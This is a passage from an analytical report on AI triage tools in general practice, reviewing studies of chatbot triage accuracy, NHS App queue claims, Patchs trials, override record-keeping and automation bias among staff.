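
All the under-triaged answers in free text counted as C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but many advised faster care than that. The four-letter scale has no option for same-day care. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. A doctor who reviewed two of the answers to these emergency cases rated both as safe.

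The answer format doesn't always shift results in the same direction. In a smaller experiment using their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models rarely or never chose the emergency department when they had to answer with a letter. All three recommended it in 25 out of 25 free-text answers.

The retest is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But it doesn't show that the figure is wrong for ChatGPT Health, which the researchers did not test because it was unavailable in their region. The original study's log lists the product's underlying model as GPT-5-mini, apparently a smaller model than most of those in the retest, so the product may have performed worse than they did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. In an earlier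 version of their paper, they blamed the format rather than the models, but they have since narrowed that claim.

The asthma case is the hardest to settle. When the six models had only symptoms and history, they mostly chose less urgent care than the emergency department in every format. With measurements and the original format, they sent the patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health did not in 13 of 16 responses. This counts against ChatGPT Health, at least as it was in January 2026. But although the three doctors in the original study agreed that asthma vignettes like these had to be emergencies, the doctor who audited the retest did not. A large part of the 52% therefore depends on a clinical judgement about this one patient.

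About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included at least one question. Neither study let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that a model gets answers to its questions before anyone scores the result.

### Psychiatric emergencies and newer models

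Most errors went the opposite way in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). The study used 112 vignettes on problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and drug use, with four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment. Each chatbot received one long message with all the relevant facts.

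The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), always by one level, recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the trials reuse a small number of cases. Of all 786 wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. The chatbots did worst with patients who needed an assessment within a week, placing them correctly only about a fifth of the time.

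In many of the missed emergencies, the chatbot identified that the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but chose the lower level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. This resembles the asthma failures, where the absence of a textbook sign outweighed the signs that were present.

The vignettes were cleaner than real patients' messages. One language model wrote them and another turned them into messages with a median length of 564 words, far more than most people would type into a triage form. Even with this much detail, two clinicians chose the same urgency level for a case only 63% of the time, which limits the meaning of any accuracy score.

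Newer models were not reliably better. The researchers could compare an older and a newer version in four model families. Overall accuracy rose by 25.0 and 6.8 percentage points in two families and fell by 5.4 and 2.7 points in the other two. The share of emergencies recognised rose in two families, fell in one and stayed the same in one. A service that accepts a supplier's model update therefore can't assume that triage has improved.

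The chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 missed emergencies, so a practice that asked staff to check only answers given with low confidence would have caught none of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT Health's confidence did not predict its accuracy after they allowed for differences in case difficulty.

### What happens when people use the models

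In all these tests, the researchers wrote the messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when members of the public write them instead. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally choose. Participants read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek care.

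On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the correct disposition in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct disposition in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Users and models both contributed to the errors, according to Ranji in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from a diagnostic research centre at the University of California, San Francisco. Users left out information or misread the reply. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or gave different answers to similar descriptions. For example, Alan, the invented patient with heart trouble, might leave out his earlier chest pain, and the model might give too much weight to the word "indigestion".

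Adding a person lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points in naming the condition but only about 12 in choosing where to go, largely because the models alone were much weaker at the second task. Knowing the likely diagnosis isn't enough to determine how soon the patient needs care, as the ketoacidosis answers also showed.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to. The three models are also old now, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A better model can generate better questions and handle vague wording, but it still depends on the patient to mention the stairs. For the NHS, this means that a supplier's tests on complete, well-written cases don't show how well the same tool will work with the public.

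### Past triage failures in a Swedish symptom checker

Swedish healthcare providers must report to the national inspectorate any event that caused or could have caused serious harm. Ilicki and colleagues collected 146 reports of failed triage or advice from 2010 to 2021 and dropped 77, mainly because they lacked detail. They turned the other 69 into vignettes. Seven doctors then each played every patient in Platform24's symptom checker, giving 483 trials.

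The researchers later excluded 93 trials. Of these, 35 came from five vignettes too vague to have one correct answer, and in the other 58 the doctor had added or left out a symptom. In 356 of the remaining 390 trials (91%), the checker gave the urgency recommended by the Swedish guidelines, RGS. It was too cautious in another nine, and counting those as safe gives the study's second figure, 94% safety.

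All 25 under-triaged trials came from four vignettes. Fourteen came from the two about children with unusual thirst or urination, for which the designers had deliberately relaxed the guideline. If that decision is accepted, safety is 97%. The other 11 trials involved patients who needed immediate assessment, and in one of them the checker advised that no assessment was needed for now.

The safety figure is high largely because of the cases chosen. About three-quarters of the trials involved patients who needed immediate care, so a checker that told everyone to seek help at once would have scored about 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. None of the patients needed only self-care. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about over-triage, which is likely to be the more common error in ordinary use.

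The cases also can't show that the checker does better than a nurse on the phone. Each one was in the register because the original triage had gone wrong. A fair comparison would include the far larger number of calls that nurses handled correctly, some of which the checker might get wrong.

The authors' ties to Platform24 are another reason for caution, because the authors decided which trials to exclude after seeing the results. They examined wrong results in detail for mistakes in the doctors' input, but checked correct results less closely. That would tend to remove more failures than successes, although the authors say that in every excluded trial the checker's result was appropriate for the symptoms entered.

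The exclusions may be the most useful finding. Seven doctors working from a written description entered information that didn't match it in 58 of the 448 trials with a clear enough vignette, about one in eight. Patients have no description to follow and may not know which symptoms matter.

The researchers also left out extremely atypical cases, such as a headache that turned out to involve a heart attack, because no symptom-based guideline would have caught them. That is reasonable for testing whether software follows the guideline, but a live service will see such patients. Using RGS as the correct answer can also hide errors. The checker's own rules come from RGS, so wrong advice caused by a weakness in the guideline would count as correct.

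### What the error rates mean for 10,000 requests

Emergencies are rarer than urgent cases in general, so false alarms can outnumber them by an even larger ratio than in the earlier table of 1,000 requests. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them emergencies, and its tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Emergency (100) | No emergency (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sent to emergency care** | 95 | 990 |
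| **Sent elsewhere** | 5 | 8,910 |

The tool misses five emergencies and raises 990 false alarms. Only about one in 11 of the patients it sends to emergency care needs it. If specificity rose to 95%, the false alarms would halve to 495. This would save the emergency department far more work than catching all five missed emergencies would add.

The five missed patients are among 8,915 people sent elsewhere, about one in 1,800. A GP who reviewed those results in random order would read hundreds without finding a mistake and could easily conclude that the tool never makes one.

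Patients in England submitted 8.6 million online consultation requests in February 2026, according to NHS England (2026). If this imaginary tool handled all of them and 1% were emergencies, it would miss 4,300 emergencies and raise about 850,000 false alarms in a month. The real share of emergencies could be quite different, many online requests are administrative, and staff still check most of them. The example shows only why a difference of one or two percentage points matters more to a national service than to a single practice.

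The miss rate is also hard to measure. If an audit found all 100 emergencies in a set of requests and confirmed that the tool had missed five, the true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. Most practices would need a long time to collect even 100 emergencies from online requests.

### Phone queues at Wealden Ridge

NHS England has not reported an error rate from the NHS App tool's trial at Wealden Ridge. The main result it has published is a 29% fall in phone queues.

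In *Miracles happen*, the newsletter Trust the Evidence reported that it couldn't find an evaluation behind the figure. NHS England's press office later said, in a reply that the newsletter reproduces, that the figure came from an internal evaluation using data from the practice's telephone system. NHS England compared the monthly average for December 2024 to April 2025, before the tool was in use, with the average for December 2025 to April 2026, when it was.

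Comparing the same months in both years was sensible, since demand for GPs rises in winter. But this is a before-and-after comparison at one practice, and in between, from October 2025, GP practices in England had to keep online requests open throughout working hours. *Almost every GP now offers online access for patients* reports that patients submitted two-thirds more online requests that month than a year earlier. NHS England's figures for February 2026 show an 85% rise on the previous February, or 53.4% after adjusting for changes in how many practices the data cover.

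Many practices without AI triage may therefore have seen shorter phone queues too. Some of the fall at Wealden Ridge probably came from this wider move online, but estimating how much would require figures from similar practices over the same months.

NHS England has not published the evaluation. The newsletter Trust the Evidence could find no account of how the queue was measured, whether the practice received fewer calls, whether staffing changed or whether the improvement lasted. On 30 August 2026, it requested the full report, the definition of "people queuing on the phone", the monthly figures and any record of who approved the 29% figure for the press release.

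According to the newsletter, a regulator had by then upheld its complaint, but it refers only to "the regulator" and doesn't quote the decision. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which handles complaints about public bodies' use of figures, is an obvious candidate, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the regulator objected to the number itself or to the lack of published evidence for it.

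### Why shorter queues don't show that patients went to the right place

Even a flawless evaluation of phone queues would not reveal misrouting. If 100 people are queuing when a practice opens and a triage tool moves 29 of them to the app, the queue falls by 29% whether all 29 go to the right service or the tool wrongly sends five of them to a pharmacy. If those five phone the practice again, the queue grows slightly, but if they go to A&E or stay at home, the practice's telephone data won't show the error.

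These figures would improve if the tool advised Alan to take an antacid for his heart emergency, because the practice would have one fewer caller and one more free appointment. The emergency would appear later in the records of an ambulance service or hospital.

The shorter waits and fewer peak-hour calls reported for Rapid Health's Smart Triage have the same limitation. They come from Groves Medical Centre, a practice in south-west London and Surrey. A shorter wait can be safer for somebody whose illness is getting worse, but it doesn't show whether the patient got the right kind of appointment. Not knowing this matters more with autonomous routing, because no member of staff sees the decision before the patient books.

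A tool that under-triages can look better than an accurate one on measures such as waiting times and available appointments, because sending more patients to self-care improves both, whether or not those patients needed a GP. A tool that over-triages patients to A&E also reduces the practice's workload, but it adds to the hospital's.

Patient satisfaction has a similar weakness. Pulse reported that, according to NHS England, satisfaction held steady at Wealden Ridge. Patients can judge whether the app was easy to use and how soon someone replied, but a patient who received reassuring advice may be content until the illness gets worse.

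Comparisons with nurses come closer to measuring routing. Ilicki and colleagues cite a Finnish primary care study in which a symptom checker and a nurse chose exactly the same urgency 53.7% of the time, and another study that found 81% agreement. Comparing them this way still means counting the nurse as correct. When the two disagree, only the patient's outcome can help show which was right, and even that is sometimes inconclusive.

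### Differences between groups of patients

A tool can work well on average but badly for some groups of patients. There is little evidence on how performance differs between groups, and none for most groups in England.

The ChatGPT Health study tested race and gender. Among patients who clearly needed a doctor within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. The data are too sparse to support Ranji's conclusion that the model lacked the biases found in earlier studies. For race, they are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage that white patients have. In the peer review, the study's researchers write that the result does not demonstrate equity.

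The test was also narrow. The prompt described some patients as Black and did not mention race for the others, while the symptoms stayed the same, so the test could only show whether the label changed a model's answer. It did not measure whether a tool interprets different ways of describing pain equally well, or whether it can assess a rash on dark skin from a photograph.

Researchers have paid little systematic attention to age. More than half of the under-triaged trials in the Swedish study involved children, but those trials all came from the single relaxed rule about thirst and urination, so they are weak evidence about children in general. When a report didn't give an adult's age, the researchers made the vignette usable by picking an age at random between 19 and 90, so the age had no connection to how the illness appeared. Mount Sinai's team lists children's care among the subjects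 it still plans to study.

It also lists languages other than English. None of the vignette studies here tested patients writing in a second language or through a relative who translates. Such patients may use simpler words and leave out the detail that separates a minor problem from an urgent one. A tool with fixed answers might suit them better than one that relies on free text, but it might suit them worse if they misunderstand an option. None of the studies described here compared the two.

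None of the studies reports accuracy for disabled patients either. Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote roughly a quarter of their messages from the viewpoint of somebody else, such as a relative, partly to represent patients too confused to write for themselves. This doesn't measure how well a tool serves people with learning disabilities, sight loss or difficulty communicating. The 29% figure from Wealden Ridge isn't broken down by age, language, ethnicity or disability.

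Differences in error rates between patient groups are hard to detect when a study includes few emergencies. Suppose a tool misses 5% of emergencies in one group and 10% in another. A study would need roughly 430 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1% of requests are emergencies, that means about 43,000 requests from each group. If one of the groups is a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, the study would need about 430,000 requests overall, far more than a trial at one practice could supply.

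A controlled trial registered with ISRCTN, a register of clinical studies, should provide some of the missing evidence. It will compare how quickly GP practices resolve urgent and emergency online requests with and without AI triage, and assess the tool's accuracy and its effects on people from different backgrounds. Accuracy figures for any online tool will exclude patients who never submit an online request because they have no smartphone or cannot manage the questions.

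## What is recorded when someone changes the tool's decision

Staff and patients catch some of a tool's errors by not following its disposition. These overrides can help a service find routing errors, but only if it stores both what the tool advised and what happened instead. For some kinds of override, services store only one of these, and for others they store neither.

### Which overrides leave a trace

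Suppose Alan, the invented patient with heart trouble, sends a request and the tool marks it as routine. A receptionist notices the words "tight feeling on the stairs" and changes the urgency to emergency. If the software keeps the tool's suggestion and the receptionist's decision in separate fields, the practice can find the change later. If the new level overwrites the old one, the record will look as if the tool had marked the request as an emergency. The same applies when staff lower the urgency.

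Staff can also change the service without changing the urgency. A receptionist who thinks a pharmacy is wrong for a patient may book a GP slot instead. The booking goes into the appointment book while the tool's recommendation stays in the triage software, so only someone who compares the two will see the disagreement.

| Override | Example | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Staff raise the urgency | Routine becomes emergency | Both levels, if the software stores them separately |
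| Staff lower the urgency | Emergency becomes routine | Both levels, if the software stores them separately |
| Staff change the service | A pharmacy referral becomes a GP appointment | A booking, possibly with no link to the tool's advice |
| The patient declines the advice on screen | A patient told to call 999 sends the request to the GP anyway | The patient's choice, if the software logs it |
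| The patient declines the advice later | A patient accepts self-care advice, then goes to A&E | The hospital's record of the visit |
| Staff bypass the tool | A patient phones and the receptionist books an appointment | An appointment, with no disposition to compare it with |

A patient who declines the advice may be right to do so. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which participants judged where cases should go before and after using ChatGPT or the symptom app Ada. When participants started with the right answer and Ada gave wrong advice, they kept their answer in 21 of 29 cases. When they started with a wrong answer and Ada gave correct advice, they switched to the right answer in 63 of 170 cases. If a log shows only that a patient declined the advice, reviewers cannot tell whether the patient was right.

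Bypassing the tool is the hardest kind of override to study because the tool never gives a disposition. A supplier can reduce the problem by putting every request through the same software. OneAdvanced's *GP Triage* advertises the online consultation service Patchs for phone and walk-in requests as well as online ones. But if a receptionist types in the request, the record may contain the receptionist's summary instead of the patient's words.

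Staff can override the tool's decision only in cases they see. In Sweden's 1177 direkt, no nurse assesses the patients whom the tool sends to self-care or an emergency department, so only the patient can decline the advice at that point.

Even when staff see a suggestion, they may not use it. *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, an interview study of Swedish healthcare professionals, found that they often only glanced at the tool's report. Those who read it were mainly interested in the patient's own description. One GP in the study saw the suggested diagnoses but did not rely on them. If that GP happened to choose the same urgency as the tool, a log would show agreement even though the suggestion had played no part.

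### What Patchs stores

Patchs, developed by Spectra Analytics and sold by OneAdvanced, has a detailed public account of what happens to its suggestions. *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024), the protocol for a trial of its AI, reports that about 1,000 practices used Patchs and about 200 of them had switched on AI triage. Brown, who leads the trial, is also Spectra's part-time chief medical officer and a shareholder. The protocol discloses this and plans an independent steering committee.

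According to a copy of a trial register entry published by Syfrah (2025), the software suggests an urgency, a clinical topic, a type of staff member to handle the request and a mode of consultation for each request. The topic determines which extra questions the patient gets. OneAdvanced also lists a "Signpost" function, which gives patients self-help advice or directs them elsewhere.

The urgency model uses the patient's free text, the type of request, and the patient's age and sex. It has three levels:

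- Emergency means that the patient could come to harm if nobody resolves the problem within 24 hours.
- Urgent means the same within 48 hours.
- Routine covers everything else.

The software flags emergencies in red and urgent requests in orange, and moves both to the top of the inbox. It also fills in the triage decisions that staff would otherwise enter themselves. Staff can change any decision they disagree with, and they leave the others as they are.

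If the model predicts an emergency, the patient immediately gets a message advising them to contact the emergency services. If it predicts an urgent problem while the practice is closed, the message recommends NHS 111. The patient can accept the advice and cancel the request, or ignore it and send the request to the practice.

A cancelled request appears in a separate folder, not in the practice's inbox, and staff's normal work doesn't require them to check that folder. If a patient cancels and then stays at home, the practice may never notice. In their main analysis, Brown and colleagues assume that patients who cancel have sought care elsewhere without delay. They plan a second analysis excluding these patients, which will show how much the results depend on that assumption but not where the patients went.

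One request can also contain several human decisions. The Patchs user guide recommends a workflow in which a receptionist reviews the request, typically within an hour, and marks its urgency. If the request needs clinical input, a clinician later records triage decisions too. Suppose the tool marks a request as routine, a receptionist raises it to emergency, and a GP phones the patient and lowers it back to routine. Brown and colleagues' main analysis uses the highest level that staff applied, so it would treat this as an emergency that the tool missed. Their second analysis uses the final decision, so it would count the tool as correct.

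Some overrides don't affect the main accuracy figure. If the tool predicts an emergency and staff lower it to urgent, the prediction still counts as correct because the figure combines the two levels. Brown and colleagues also plan to report the levels separately. They count a prediction as correct when staff leave it unchanged, whether or not anyone considered it.

The most dangerous disagreements occur when staff find an emergency that the tool marked as routine. Spectra's clinical safety team investigates these cases, along with safety incidents that practices report. The researchers will review the team's findings to see whether the risk is higher for particular topics or groups of patients.

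The developers also use staff and patient responses to monitor and retrain the tool, according to Syfrah's copy of the register entry. The first version of the urgency model was trained on 43,998 requests to 52 practices to predict the flags that staff had applied. An override can therefore become training data, even when the staff member made a mistake.

### The two registered studies of Patchs

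Brown and colleagues' trial, ISRCTN10744072, aims to recruit at least 20 practices with AI triage and 20 without it. Spectra offers the AI to one group and doesn't contact the other until 12 months later, because practices that knew they had to wait might lose interest in Patchs. Any practice can still ask for the AI in the meantime.

The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff complete late, meaning after 48 hours for urgent requests and 24 hours for emergencies. In earlier data on 122,504 requests, 6.5% were urgent or emergency, and staff completed about a quarter of these late. The researchers want to be able to detect a fall from 25% to 20%. They will also measure how often patients cancel, how long staff take to act on a request, how many requests go to clinicians, and how many patients visit A&E or have an emergency admission.

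The trial's definition of an urgent request could make the AI look better than it is. In practices without AI, a request counts as urgent only if staff mark it urgent, but in practices with AI, it also counts if the tool flags it and staff leave the flag in place. Suppose a practice has 100 urgent requests and completes 25 of them late. If the tool adds 25 unnecessary flags, and staff leave them unchanged and complete those requests on time, the share completed late falls from 25% to 20% (25 of 125). The researchers are looking for exactly this improvement, but no seriously ill patient has received faster care. Brown and colleagues plan another analysis that uses the tool's predictions to define urgency in both groups, which should expose this problem.

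The ISRCTN register entry *AI triage in general practice* (2024) marks the study as completed, with an end date of 30 April 2026. It lists a protocol and an analysis plan but no results. The entry was last edited in November 2024, so results may have appeared elsewhere since then.

Brown and colleagues report earlier accuracy figures. The model identified 84% of urgent and emergency requests in the data that Spectra had set aside for testing. In 2021, it identified 94% of those among 19,805 new requests to 14 early-adopting practices. Both figures treat staff decisions as the correct answers, and neither shows how many false alarms the tool raised.

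The second study, NCT07237919, runs from April 2025 to July 2029, with data expected on 226,821 participants. It will test whether AI can replicate clinicians' triage decisions. The University of Manchester will build new versions of the Patchs models using four methods, one of them a large language model, and run the best versions in the background at practices without AI triage. Staff there won't see the predictions, so their decisions can't be influenced by them. Practices that already use the AI will then get the new models through ordinary software updates, and the researchers will measure how often staff and patients agree with the models' predictions.

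The main outcome is the F1 score of each model, which combines two rates. One is recall, another name for sensitivity, and the other is precision, the share of flagged requests that deserved the flag. The formula is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed cases)

The hypothetical tool in the first table, with 45 correct flags, 190 false alarms and five missed cases, would have an F1 score of 90 / 285, or 0.32. This is far below its overall accuracy because F1 ignores the many easy cases that the tool correctly marks as not urgent. However, F1 gives a missed emergency the same weight as an unnecessary flag, which few doctors would accept. A service should therefore ask for both rates as well as the F1 score.

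The study is due to end more than a year after the NHS App tool should have reached every user.

### What a usable override record contains

The table shows an invented record for Alan. In this version, the tool sends him to a pharmacy, and a nurse overrides that decision after phoning him.

| Field | Alan's record | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 48213 | Software |
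| Patient's own words | "Indigestion since last night. Tight feeling on the stairs." | Patient |
| Questions and answers | Chest pain? No. Worse when active? Yes. Fever or vomiting? No. | Software and patient |
| Software and model version | Release 5.2, urgency model 14 | Software |
| Tool's disposition | Routine, pharmacy | Software |
| Confidence, if any | 0.6% probability of an emergency | Software |
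| What staff saw | Summary and urgency; opened full answers at 08:31; did not open GP record | Software |
| New decision | Emergency, ambulance | Nurse |
| Role of the person | Practice nurse | Software, from the login |
| Time | Request 08:14, override 08:36 | Software |
| Reason code | Tool missed something in the request | Nurse |
| Free text | "Phoned him. Points to middle of chest. Had chest pain 3 years ago." | Nurse |
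| Later outcome | Hospital treated a narrowed heart artery | Hospital, two weeks later |

Alan's words and answers show that the tool gave too little weight to the sentence about the stairs, and that the question about chest pain didn't help him recognise his symptom. The reason code covers only the first fault. A supplier that received only the code might improve how the software reads free text but leave the confusing question in place.

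The version number shows which version of the tool made the mistake. Without it, the supplier can't easily tell whether an update fixed the problem or caused it. Brown and colleagues identify the urgency model in their trial by a 32-character code, which is precise enough for this purpose.

The entry for what staff saw helps explain how the nurse reached her decision. She could have noticed the mention of stairs if she opened the full answers, but not if she saw only "routine, pharmacy". A record that she opened the answers shows that they were on her screen, but doesn't prove that she read them.

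The staff member's role matters because receptionists and clinicians may apply different standards. For this reason, Brown and colleagues plan to analyze clinicians' decisions separately. They also want to examine whether errors vary with how experienced staff are with Patchs.

The outcome shows whether the override helped. If Alan had turned out to have ordinary indigestion, the rest of the record could have looked the same, and the nurse's decision might still have been reasonable given what she knew at 08:36. A reviewer therefore needs to see the information available at that time as well as the diagnosis.

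The data that Spectra shares with the Manchester researchers include much of this. The list covers:

- the tool's predictions and the staff's triage decisions
- the role of the staff who processed the request
- the times at which the patient submitted it and staff completed it
- any advice the patient saw, and whether the patient cancelled

The record doesn't include a reason for changing a decision, a confidence score or the patient's free text. Spectra's own database holds more, since the model needs the text to make its predictions.

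The free text is especially important in Patchs because patients answer open-ended questions in their own words. According to *Patient experiences of an online consultation system*, the chatbot's questions are fixed for each type of request. A reviewer could therefore reconstruct most of the exchange from the question set and the patient's replies.

Other tools keep parts of such a record. 1177 direkt keeps the patient's original answers, and Visiba Triage keeps the diagnoses that clinicians enter. It is unclear from these features alone whether either tool also keeps a history of staff overrides.

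Buyers can also check a supplier's safety documents. iPLATO's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2025) covers the company's triage product and has sections on hazards, existing controls and steps that healthcare organisations can take. If a hazard list shows that a supplier relies on staff to catch wrong results, the buyer should ask what the software stores when staff catch one.

Smart Triage lets patients book straight away. If the practice later moves a patient to another appointment, the appointment book may show only a cancellation and a new booking. A buyer or evaluator of the NHS App tool would need to know whether the system keeps the original proposal after a clinician changes it.

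### Why the pieces are hard to join

No single system is likely to hold Alan's complete record. The supplier's log contains his answers and the tool's disposition. His GP record contains his medical history and, eventually, a letter from the hospital. The telephone system has the nurse's call, and the emergency department has his test results and diagnosis.

Patchs can save a request to the GP record, but its user guide places this step after staff have completed all their tasks. The guide also treats telephone consultations as taking place outside Patchs. If the nurse phones Alan and then sends an ambulance, the log will include her reason for the override only if she goes back and enters it.

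The systems also identify people differently. GP and hospital records use the NHS number, which is unique to each patient. A telephone system may have only the phone number Alan called from, which he might share with his wife. If the supplier's log uses its own request number, someone has to keep a secure list that links that number to Alan's NHS number.

Without such a list, researchers can compare only groups. In the Patchs trial, Spectra gives each patient a random number and then erases the key that links it to the patient. The researchers link the Patchs data to A&E data by GP practice. They can find out whether A&E visits rose at a practice after it switched on the AI, but not whether a particular patient who cancelled a request went to A&E.

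A practice's total number of A&E visits could hide harm. If ten patients wrongly receive self-care advice and later go to A&E, while ten others avoid unnecessary visits, the total stays the same.

Alan might go to hospital an hour after his request or three days later, and he might go for an unrelated injury. Whoever links the records also has to decide which visits to count and how long after the request to look for them.

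### Overriding the tool and correcting it

An override changes one patient's route but leaves the tool the same for later patients until someone corrects it. After the nurse sends Alan an ambulance on Tuesday, another man who types the same words on Wednesday can still be advised to visit a pharmacy, as Alan was.

How an override leads to a correction depends on the engine. In 1177 direkt, somebody must decide whether a nurse's objection justifies changing the rule. In Patchs, the developers can include staff decisions in the data for the next model. One override among tens of thousands of requests may make no noticeable difference to that model, so a supplier that relies on retraining alone could leave a rare but dangerous fault in place.

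Patchs also lets each practice turn features on and off at any time. Switching off the advice to patients affects everyone who uses that practice's form, but nobody at other practices. If the practice doesn't record the date of the change, a later drop in cancelled requests could be mistaken for a change in patients' behaviour.

Each correction needs its own record of the fault, the cases that revealed it, the change, the person who approved the change and the first version that contains it. Reviewers can then use the version number in each override record to check whether the correction worked. It probably didn't work if nurses keep overriding the same result for men like Alan after model 15 replaces model 14.

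Some overrides do not justify correcting the urgency model. For example, a receptionist may replace a pharmacy referral with a GP appointment because the pharmacy has closed early. The fault is then in the directory of services, and retraining the model on that decision could make it worse.

### The cost of keeping records

Staff don't have to fill in most of the fields in Alan's record, because the software already has the request, version, disposition and times. The nurse enters only the new decision, the reason code and the free text, and she would have to enter the decision anyway.

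The remaining work depends on how often staff have to explain their decisions. Brown and colleagues assume that a practice receives about 50 urgent and emergency online requests a month. If these make up 6.5% of the total, the practice receives about 770 requests a month. If staff override the tool on one in ten and spend 20 seconds explaining each override, the explanations take about 26 minutes a month. Explaining every decision, including those that agreed with the tool, would take more than four hours.

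If staff have to give a reason for changing the tool's decision but not for accepting it, accepting it is easier on a busy morning, and even 20 seconds of extra work can affect what they choose. The software should therefore let staff send the patient to the right place first and ask for the reason afterwards.

Reason codes can quickly become meaningless. With a long list, busy staff may pick the first option or "other". A short list could separate the problems that need different responses:

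- the tool missed or misread something in the request
- the patient gave new information
- the medical record changed the picture
- the recommended service was closed or full
- the patient preferred another service

Only the first reason clearly points to a fault in the triage engine, although new information may reveal a question the tool should have asked. If "other" becomes the most common choice, the practice should read the free text and revise the list.

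Full records also create privacy risks for patients and staff. They contain details of a patient's health, and free text may mention relatives. Patchs logs which pages users visit as well as the decisions they enter, and a manager could in principle use similar data to monitor individual employees. Staff who fear this may override the tool less often or explain their decisions less honestly. Many analyses need only the staff member's role, so named logins can be kept in a restricted log for investigations.

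Patients can opt out of sharing their anonymised Patchs data with the University of Manchester and still use the service. According to ISRCTN, the researchers won't share the trial data with other teams because participants agreed to share it only with the university. This protects patients but prevents outside researchers from checking the analysis against the original data.

How long to keep the records is also a compromise. The university will keep its research data for five years after it publishes the results and then erase them. A practice has to keep its override records for any legal minimum period, but it should also consider how slowly some errors come to light. A missed heart attack may be obvious within days, while a routing error that delays a cancer diagnosis may not become clear for a year or more. If the practice has deleted the patient's answers by then, it may be unable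 to find out why the diagnosis was late.

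## What override rates do and do not show

An override rate is the share of a tool's suggestions that staff change. Any service that keeps override records can calculate it, but a low rate is not enough to show that the tool is accurate. Nurses might change only 2% of a tool's dispositions because they checked every case and found little wrong, or because they accepted almost everything without reading it.

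Two reviewers can also have the same override rate but override very different suggestions. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 60 of them wrong, and reviewers A and B each check them all.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 30 | 54 |
| Correct suggestions changed needlessly | 40 | 16 |
| All overrides | 70 (7%) | 70 (7%) |
| Wrong suggestions left in place | 30 | 6 |
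| Wrong dispositions after review | 70 | 22 |

The last row is based on the assumption that every needless change turns a correct disposition into a wrong one. If so, reviewer A misdirects more patients than the tool alone, which would have misdirected only 60. The harm also depends on the direction of A's 40 needless changes. Raising the urgency would mostly waste time and money, but lowering it could be dangerous in some cases.

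The override rate is also a poor measure of the tool's accuracy. If 60 of the tool's 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 6% of the suggestions. A reviewer who misses 50 of those errors would override only 1%, but so would a reviewer who catches every error from a tool that makes 10 errors in 1,000 suggestions.

To tell whether an override was justified, a service has to know whether the suggestion was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment outside medicine with members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy, counts following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An override rate combines rejections of correct and wrong advice, and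 leaves out the wrong advice that people followed.

### Why staff accept wrong suggestions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking problems it fails to flag. A nurse would show the first if she accepted the tool's wrong advice to send Alan to a pharmacy. She would show the second if the tool put his request at the bottom of her list and she therefore didn't look at it until the afternoon. In both cases, the log would show that staff had left the disposition unchanged.

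The report also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A triage screen that requires one click to accept a suggestion and five to override it could therefore lower the override rate even if the tool had not improved.

A team led by Dane Morey at Ohio State University ran the experiment closest to triage, which the university describes in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). In a simulated remote-monitoring service, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each looked at ten patients and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes pointing out relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

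Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the prediction was most wrong. These percentages are changes in a score based on the concern ratings, not shares of patients. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction, shown as a solid red bar. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 nurses were too few to show whether qualified staff would be better at resisting wrong predictions.

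Practising clinicians also did worse with wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for acute respiratory failure, using real hospital cases. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. When the model was wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI.

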